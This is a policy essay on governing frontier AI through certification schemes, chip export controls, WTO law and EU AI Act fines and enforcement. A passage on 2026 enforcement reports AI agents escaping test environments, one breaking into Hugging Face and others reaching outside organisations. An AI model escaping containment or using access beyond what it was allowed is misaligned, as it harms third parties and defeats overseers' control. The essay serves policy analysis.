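- A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too. It would have to refuse unlicensed customers, account for its chips and report who was training frontier models.

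The suggested limit on training is low by current standards. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and the limit would apply to models trained with a twentieth of that.

The IAIO would then audit the state to check that it had adopted the standards and that its regulator could enforce them. The auditors would probably also check whether the system achieved defined results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it assesses countries' controls on money laundering. They would not normally inspect the companies, because an inspector who learned how a leading model works could pass the secret to a rival state. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but its own authorities would still impose any penalties.

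This arrangement should make the scheme easier for the United States and China to accept. But it also leaves the most important inspections to governments that want their own developers to win. An auditor who can examine the regulator but not the laboratory may find it hard to tell whether the regulator is strict or just keeps good records.

Trade restrictions would give the certificate its value. Members would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should have to adopt both bans to be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes a fresh political decision, and each government would rather another one bore the burden. If the bans were already in national law, governments would have to act together to avoid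 enforcing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one key market could set off a series of others.

The import ban would be hard to apply as written. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips but not a chatbot delivered over the internet, and they can't tell by looking at a car whether engineers designed it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would have to develop further. A ban limited to AI models and services would be more practical, though it would put less pressure on countries that mainly export goods. Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid licensing a project by moving it into its defence ministry.

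Scholefield and colleagues compare the scheme to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market. The Act applies to the system and its provider, wherever the provider is based. Certifying whole countries puts more pressure on governments than the Act does, but it also punishes careful companies for their governments' failings.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the scheme by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that it could begin with a few major players. That is probably right, provided they are the right players. Without the United States, the scheme would lack the leading chip designers and a very large market.

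### Withholding chips

Chips are easier to control than software, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones since October 2022, mainly to hold back China. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using these controls as an incentive for safety. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, exporters would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries whose regulation of frontier AI met international standards. A new International AI Agency would check whether countries met them. Belfield takes the design from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties exports of nuclear material to inspections.

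He sets out four stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique number and record its movements from factory to data centre. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the register. In the second stage, suppliers would document every transfer, and auditors would check at random that chips were where the records placed them. In the third, chips would have built-in features that might confirm their location or limit how many can work together. In the last stage, exporters would begin refusing sales to countries that lacked certified regulation, and a country that later met the standards could buy again.

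The agreement would need few members, because most of the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many steps depend on one to three companies. It would also leave most trade alone, since Belfield estimates that the chips in question make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. Stockpiling would not help buyers for long, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next. Developers would need more chips within a year or two, so suppliers would keep influence over them that a funder can lose once a grant is spent.

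Belfield expects resentment from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no strong regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. They might see the agreement as dividing the world into states that are allowed to have advanced AI and states that are not. He also responds to the objection that the agreement would antagonise China. The 2024 controls shut China out whatever it did, he says, whereas under the agreement it would at least know how to regain access.

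That is his best argument, because a flat ban gives its target no reason to behave differently. But the United States restricts chips for military and commercial reasons, and a certificate of good regulation would not remove those reasons. If Beijing expected Washington to refuse on other grounds, it would see little to gain from earning the certificate.

### Coalitions with rising penalties

Both schemes mostly keep outsiders from buying or selling. Some more recent proposals would go further and punish countries for continuing dangerous research.

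*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes an agreement that countries could start without the United States or China. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is a worldwide system of verification. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would list forbidden steps in AI research, each with a penalty fixed in advance. As a non-member took more dangerous steps, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

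All members would impose each penalty at the same time. The target would know the consequences of a given step in advance, and could not easily single out one member for revenge.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The EU has roughly 18 per cent of output but less than 6 per cent of population. Together with India, it would meet both thresholds, with about 21 per cent of output and 23 per cent of population. Such a coalition would also include ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. But it would have few leading AI developers, and its members would be sanctioning their own largest customers.

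The United States could also break the coalition by offering one member a favourable trade deal or threatening it alone. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, though they would make governments slower to join. The plan depends on leaders who fear superintelligence more than a quarrel with Washington or Beijing. The proposal concedes that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence.

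Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) avoid this weakness in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by having the United States and China lead the coalition. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. In a post defending the draft, MIRI says that countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications, and poorer members would receive technical help. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services and could not buy chips. Any country that came close to building superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyber operations against the project, and as a last resort the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

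Under MIRI's plan, a state that leaves the agreement would have twelve months to help neutralise its own large chip clusters, and would remain subject to penalties afterwards. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power cooperating like this. The plan also has the two leading AI states, the United States and China, as founders, so the hardest part of the problem is solved before the agreement begins. The penalties would then be for smaller countries, which those two could probably restrain by other means.

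### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Department of Commerce issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, is the closest any government has come to conditional access on a world scale. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the framework required a licence to export advanced computing chips anywhere in the world. Exceptions to the requirement sorted countries into three groups.

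The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused. Nearly every other country faced a cap of about 50,000 of the leading chips of the day for 2025 to 2027, although small orders did not count towards it. This middle group included India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 members of the EU.

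A country in the middle group could double its cap if its government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A company could get a much larger allowance by becoming a "validated end user". To qualify, it had to protect its data centres to a level close to the US government's standard for its own sensitive cloud services, guard against theft by insiders, reduce its dependence on suppliers from embargoed countries and report on its chips. American cloud companies could qualify for projects around the world, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country.

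According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule also placed new controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy. The controls applied to the most advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

These conditions required a validated data centre to be secure against theft, but they did not require anyone to test the models trained in it for dangerous behaviour. The rule also placed no safety duty on developers in the United States, where most frontier research takes place. It did show that a government could write detailed conditions for access to chips and vary them by country, as Belfield's agreement would require. The Commerce Department could have added safety tests to the conditions, but it was mainly trying to protect an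 American lead.

Exporters had 120 days to prepare, and a year for a few provisions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced compute resources* (2025). They never had to comply, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether buyers would have met the conditions. Belfield expected the complaint about second-class status, which in this case came from the supplier's own government and is a warning that such conditions may cause resentment.

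The bureau promised a replacement, Morrison Foerster reports, but over the following months Washington instead set different terms for different buyers. In November 2025 it allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which was powerful but no longer the best. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, the exporter must show that American customers will not go short, and the buyer must have adequate security procedures. Total sales of any chip to China cannot exceed half the volume sold in the United States. A separate tariff gives the US government 25 per cent of the value of chips that pass through the country on the way to China.

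In 2026 the US government also applied export controls to finished models, including two of Anthropic's. There are now more conditions on exports, but they protect American supply, revenue and secrets. Under the January rule, a laboratory tests the hardware, but the buyer can train any model on it except for military uses.

### What WTO law allows

A safety club would restrict trade, so its members would need a defence under WTO law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, including chips, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, probably including online chatbots. Both require a country to treat all WTO members alike. The GATT also forbids most bans on imports and exports, so refusing to sell chips would need an exception.

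Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that their scheme would qualify. They rely partly on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which lets countries set safety requirements for products and favours those based on international standards, which the IAIO could write. The agreement helps less than they suggest. It covers goods, so it might protect a rule on robots but not one on chatbots. And in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members, so a club that admitted countries by invitation could not rely on its own standards.

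Suppose Canada joins the scheme and bans AI services from Brazil, which has no certificate, but admits similar services from Japan. Brazil then complains to the WTO.

Brazil would probably win the first round. Canada treats a Brazilian chatbot worse than a Japanese one, and would have to persuade the panel that a certificate makes them different services. Canada has also promised to open its market in computer services. In 2005, the Appellate Body ruled that the United States had broken this kind of promise by banning online gambling from Antigua, because a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero.

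Canada would then turn to the general exceptions in Article XIV of the GATS, which permit measures necessary to protect life or health or to maintain public order. Trager and colleagues list what a panel weighs in deciding whether a measure is necessary: how important the aim is, how far the measure serves it, how much trade it restricts, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Canada has a good case if the banned models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a poor one if the ban also covers a program that only translates text. Brazil would point to the obvious alternative of testing each model and admitting the safe ones.

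Even a necessary ban must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably. The best precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which the Appellate Body ruled against in 1998. One reason was that the ban kept out shrimp from boats that used the equipment American law required, because their home country was not certified. Another was that the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not with others. The United States then changed its rules to accept programmes that were comparable in effect, let in turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries and offered to negotiate. The Appellate Body accepted the revised ban in 2001.

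Canada could do the same. It could negotiate with Brazil, accept different rules that achieve the same safety, and admit any Brazilian model that passed an equivalent test. It would also have to hold Canadian developers to the same standard, since the United States lost the gambling case partly because its law appeared to let American firms take remote bets on horse races. But once careful Brazilian companies can qualify by themselves, they have less reason to press their government for better regulation. The changes that would make the ban lawful would therefore also weaken the pressure on Brazil's government that certifying countries was meant to create.

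The remaining defence, which Trager and colleagues also cite, is the security exception, which allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security. Governments have claimed that this wording leaves the decision entirely to them, but in 2019 a panel hearing a dispute between Russia and Ukraine decided that it could check whether the conditions for using the exception existed. The condition most likely to apply is a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2022 another panel found that no such emergency justified American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Canada could hardly claim an emergency with Brazil, but the United States would have a better claim against China. It could also argue that advanced chips have military uses, which the GATT treats as a separate ground. In December 2022 China requested WTO consultations over the American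 chip controls, the first stage of a dispute.

Without a working Appellate Body, a country that loses a case over its ban can appeal and leave the winner waiting indefinitely for permission to retaliate. Some members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals instead. According to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, this arrangement has 26 members, or 53 counting the EU's states separately, and has decided only a handful of cases, compared with 195 that the Appellate Body reviewed. In one of the arbitrated cases, the EU won an intellectual property dispute with China. The United States is not part of the arrangement, but Canada and Brazil are, so Brazil could get a final ruling.

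Retaliation might do little for Brazil anyway. After Antigua won the gambling case, arbitrators allowed it to suspend obligations to the United States worth $21 million a year, but the United States kept its ban. A large excluded state need not wait for WTO permission to retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other industries need, and suspended them a few weeks later as part of a truce with the United States. A coalition that cut off a country like China could not count on the WTO to protect it from retaliation.

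### Does denial teach the excluded to do without?

A country that cannot buy chips has a reason to make them. If it succeeds, the suppliers permanently lose their leverage over how it develops AI.

China is the main test, and its effort to build its own chip industry began before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added a third round of about $47 billion in 2024. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), its leading chipmaker, surprised many observers in 2023 by producing an advanced processor for a Huawei phone without the most modern printing machines. Huawei also designs AI chips, and in September 2025 it announced a plan for new models every year until 2028. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases of foreign chips, and that month its internet regulator reportedly told large Chinese companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had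 designed to comply with the American controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but also in not playing down a rival. Some of Huawei's supply also relied on foreign parts. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of its AI processors and found a component made by TSMC in Taiwan, which had officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the chip-printing machine that only ASML sells. It had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

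Belfield replies that existing controls already give China this incentive, so his agreement would add little to it. He also wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that home-grown supply was "years if not decades away". Evidence from 2025 supports "years" better than "decades". MIRI likewise calls China's progress slow, without giving figures, and adds that an excluded country's stock would lose value as chips wear out and become obsolete. However, MIRI's plan has China as a founding member. If China joined, almost nobody outside the coalition could make advanced chips, but if it stayed out, the coalition would be excluding the one country with a serious chance of replacing what it lost.

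An excluded country can also learn to use fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia processors, few for a model that did well against American ones. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could in theory cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power, but expects this to take a country with little computing power many years. DeepSeek's result makes that less reassuring, although the company used American chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to meet the export rules of the time.

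The defenders' better answer is that a country with a dependable way to earn access has less need to make its own chips. A simple calculation shows how dependable that access must be. Suppose a government expects to lose $200 billion over ten years if foreign suppliers cut it off, and could avoid the loss by spending $50 billion on its own factories. It will build them if it puts the chance of a cut-off above one in four. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the United States stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, agreed to allow them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and then opened the way to sales of a stronger chip. After these changes, a Chinese official would be unlikely to put the chance of another cut-off as low as one in four, and a safety condition would give the United States one more reason to stop sales.

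## The case for binding law with fines

A developer that owns its chips and doesn't want a grant can turn down most of the offers described so far. It still has to obey the law wherever it sells, even if its managers don't care about safety, and supporters of binding law start from this fact.

A law can also protect a careful company from rivals that take less care. If the authorities reliably take away whatever a company gains by rushing, its competitors no longer have to fear that rushing will let it win. A voluntary accord with a government gives weaker protection, because a company can leave it just when competition is most intense.

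Baum warned that penalties may come too late for the worst outcomes. Legislators can partly avoid this problem by fining companies that skip required precautions, such as tests, even if their models never harm anyone.

### When a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and fines it, F is the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker made this reasoning standard in 1968. The chance p covers everything between the breach and the payment. If a regulator notices half of all breaches and wins half of its cases, p is only a quarter.

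The EU can fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion a year. Suppose this company could release its next model three months early by skipping a round of safety tests. If being first raises its sales over those months by a tenth from the usual $12.5 billion, and half of the extra revenue is profit, the company gains $625 million. Even the maximum fine deters it only if p, the probability of being fined, is above 625/1,500, or about 42 per cent.

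A company ten times as large would have the same threshold, because both the fine and the gain grow with turnover. The threshold depends much more on the chance of detection and the value of a lead. The table shows the longest lead that the maximum fine would deter the company from seeking.

| Chance that the regulator catches and fines the company | Expected fine | If a month's lead is worth $100 million | If it is worth $250 million | If it is worth $500 million |
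|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 million | 1.5 months | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 25% | $375 million | 3.75 months | 1.5 months | 0.75 months |
| 50% | $750 million | 7.5 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | 15 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Investors may value a lead much more highly. If they value the company at $1 trillion and being first raises that by 1 per cent, its owners gain $10 billion. That is more than six times the maximum fine, so the fine would not deter them even if detection were certain.

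Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026. The law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover for a first offence. Google's parent company took in about $400 billion in 2025, so the fine was roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of turnover, or a fortieth of the ceiling. A fine at a fortieth of the AI ceiling would cost the invented company about $38 million. The company might also pay years later. If it can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a $1.5 billion fine due in three years is equivalent to paying about $1.13 billion today.

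These calculations leave out bad publicity, the loss of staff and customers, and the many managers who obey the law because it is the law. Companies will therefore often comply even when the expected fine is well below the gain from breaking the law. But a race puts the most pressure on the managers who are tempted to weigh the fine against the gain.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is the main law of this kind. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

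Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. These are the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, ten times the limit that Trager and colleagues suggested for their licences. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Under Article 55 it must also:

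- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

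A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains one way to comply. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while X accepted only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign. A company that refuses the code still has the same duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now ask a provider for documents and, if the answers are not enough, evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets evaluators demand the source code, the model's weights and the means to inspect and alter its internal state while it runs. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal their work, so that it is harder for the company to prepare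 its model for the test.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation raises a serious concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, and the Commission generally has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine.

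The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. This gives providers a financial reason to respond, but a company that has already committed a serious breach risks a fine of the same size if it answers truthfully, so it may still be tempted to lie.

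The Act allows higher fines for the practices it bans. Since 2 December 2026, these have included AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maker of such an app could therefore be fined a larger share of its turnover than a developer that failed to check whether its model could help build a biological weapon.

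### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission began by sending AI providers letters requesting information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first letters to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, the day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

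One set of requests went to some of the most advanced developers and dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Chinese companies had also received requests and that the Commission was reviewing the replies.

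Several accidents during the summer had made the security questions more urgent. In July an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described investigations of both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

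On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss the loss of control over models. On 6 November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

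By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a market restriction or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". In the first four months, the Commission had only asked questions. That pace is normal for the Commission, though. It began investigating Meta under another law, the Digital Services Act, in 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*.

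The letters discuss the chance of detection more than the size of fines. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Scientific Panel's experts worried that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reports. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check them.

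As the victim of a break-in, Hugging Face could notice it, but a developer that cuts its safety tests from six weeks to two leaves no victim to raise the alarm. The people most likely to know are the developer's employees, so the AI Office's whistleblower tool may do more to raise p, the chance of detection, than a few extra inspectors would. Regular outside audits could raise it further if auditors can measure safety well enough.

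### What the research exemption leaves out

The EU AI Act was designed to regulate products. Its Recital 25 says the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. Article 2 therefore excludes models that exist solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This seriously limits the Act as a tool for steering research.

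Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies when a model escapes. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen escapes. A Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once an escaped model has an impact on the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. This gives the Commission only limited support, because the Act defines such a test as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent's breakout from a closed environment hardly fits that definition.

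The official's reading would make developers pay for better walls around their tests. It would not affect what they build behind them.

Companies may also use a powerful model for months without selling it, for instance to write code and design its successor. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's own report, a research model available only inside the company played the broadest confirmed part in the attack on Hugging Face. She argues that models kept in-house may still fall under the Act. This argument is plausible for a model that helps provide a service to European customers, but weaker for one that only helps researchers in San Francisco, because the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU.

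The Act can still influence research on models that a company intends to sell. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and the provider must assess risks throughout that life. A sensible developer will therefore plan its tests and security before training begins. It will also want better tests, which creates paid work for safety researchers. But the Act doesn't require developers to spend a set amount on safety research, share findings with rivals or wait for them to catch up on safety. A developer that keeps its strongest model inside the company avoids much of the pressure, at least until it wants revenue from that model.

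Some American states go a little further. Huxiu reports that an Illinois law lists development among the activities that trigger its rules, and that state laws cover internal use by requiring risk assessments and annual outside audits, although the main disclosure duties still depend on release. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Legislators can therefore regulate unreleased models. The EU could do the same by narrowing its exemption for models above the 10^25 threshold. This would affect almost no university research, because universities can seldom afford such training runs.

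### Agreements without fines

Governments have also agreed on two sets of AI rules that rely on reporting instead of fines. Both have attracted countries that would be unlikely to accept the EU's powers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed immediately, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It commits states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess its risks and effects. It applies fully to public authorities, but each state can choose how to address the risks from private companies.

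The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That wording would suit a dangerous experiment better than the AI Act's does, because it depends on what the test might do rather than whether the product is on sale. But enforcement is weak. Each state reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and at intervals afterwards. If a state has done little, the others can discuss the matter with it, but they can't fine it or its companies.

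Governments adopted the OECD's AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, but no company has to change a model because of them. The Principles call for AI that is robust, secure and safe, and the revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm. The G20, which includes China, adopted principles based on them in 2019. The OECD also collects and compares countries' AI policies, so officials can see what other governments have tried.

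The Hiroshima Process reporting framework is more demanding for companies. The OECD launched it in February 2025 so that developers could describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Its questionnaire covers risk identification and management, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI content, safety research and wider social benefits. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several Japanese technology companies and a Korean preparatory school.

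In its review of those reports, the OECD found that many organisations combine technical tests with red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Larger technology companies tended to have more developed methods, and few other organisations had tools for labelling AI content. The review is useful to small developers that want to copy good practice. It is little evidence of the reports' accuracy, because the organisations describe themselves and the OECD publishes their answers without auditing them. It also can't show whether the framework changed anyone's conduct, since a company that already tests its models can report this with almost no effort.

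The same company might send similar answers to the OECD and the AI Office. Exaggerating its safety tests to the OECD risks embarrassment, while exaggerating them to the AI Office risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its turnover. However, the OECD can ask for more than the law requires without starting a legal dispute, and a regulator can later make the best practices mandatory.

### Paying the fine or leaving the market

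Critics object that rich companies will treat fines as a cost of business. A 2000 study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini suggests that fines can even make behaviour worse. Six of the ten day-care centres they studied in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty and begun to see lateness as a service they could buy. A large developer might see a fine of $38 million in much the same way, though a fine of $1.5 billion is a very different matter.

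An American bill has a similar weakness. In September 2026, two senators proposed penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Over the 90 days that the hypothetical company gains by skipping its tests, one violation would cost it at most $22.5 million. The fines would outweigh its $625 million gain only if regulators were certain to catch the company and could prove at least 28 violations, each lasting the full 90 days. But a daily penalty does grow with the length of the breach, which gives a company a reason to stop.

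Critics also warn that companies will withhold products from countries with strict laws. In 2024 Meta kept new AI models out of the EU and Apple postponed its main AI features there, both citing European regulation. Europeans then lose useful products without becoming much safer from research accidents, because an AI agent that escapes in California can still reach a server in Paris.

Supporters reply that the Commission's strongest power is its control over access to the EU market. Suppose the invented company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, or $10 billion a year, and half of that is profit. Four months of exclusion would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than the maximum fine, and the loss would begin on the first day instead of after years of proceedings. A company that expected both a year's exclusion and the maximum fine would stand to lose $6.5 billion. About a 10 per cent chance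 of detection would then be enough to outweigh the $625 million it gains by skipping the tests, compared with 42 per cent for the fine alone.

The same figures make withdrawal somewhat less of a worry. A purely profit-driven company would leave the EU market for good only if the rules there cost it more than $5 billion a year, and safety tests should cost far less. It might still delay a product to save a smaller sum or to put pressure on the regulator. The Commission would also hesitate to ban a model that European hospitals and businesses use every day, and companies know this. The US government adds to the pressure on the EU. After the Google fine, Soares reports, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

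Another reply is to place duties on individuals, because shareholders pay a company's fine while the managers who took the risk may keep their bonuses. The AI Act has no penalty of this kind for executives, but other laws do. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a named senior manager can be criminally liable if the company fails to answer the regulator's questions properly. A law could likewise require the head of a laboratory to certify that a model has passed its safety tests before staff start using it.

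Such a duty would work even where the company's gain is too large for any fine to outweigh, because a manager cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or customers. It would need careful drafting, as honest managers might refuse to sign anything uncertain and dishonest ones might avoid learning about problems. European courts would also find it hard to reach an executive who lives in California. California's courts could reach that executive, but SB 53 provides only civil penalties for companies, of up to $1 million per violation, which the invented company takes in about every ten minutes.

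## The case against: too little money and no hold on the leading powers

Grants, chip controls and fines all depend on governments that are willing to use them. Sceptics argue that the willing governments have too little money to matter, and that the two with the most power over AI research, the United States and China, will not accept limits on it. They also warn that governments can use the same tools to discourage safety rules, and that an international body in charge of the tools would be slow and easy to avoid.

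### The money on each side

The UN's $3 billion target for its Global Fund on AI, which would mainly build skills and computing capacity in poorer countries, is about 0.4 per cent of the capital spending that four large technology companies planned for 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in total, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results and Tom's Hardware reported.

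*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, makes a similar comparison for regulators. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. In 2023 Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years. According to Chatham House, major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. That implies spending of more than £5 billion a year, which is believable only for the largest laboratories.

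A public fund would also struggle to hire. At the end of 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's employees received an average of about $1.5 million in shares. The largest normal grant from Britain's Alignment Project is £1 million, or roughly $1.35 million, and it has to support a whole team. A few researchers earn far more. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old about $250 million over four years, which is about as much every seven months as the Alignment Project's entire £27 million.

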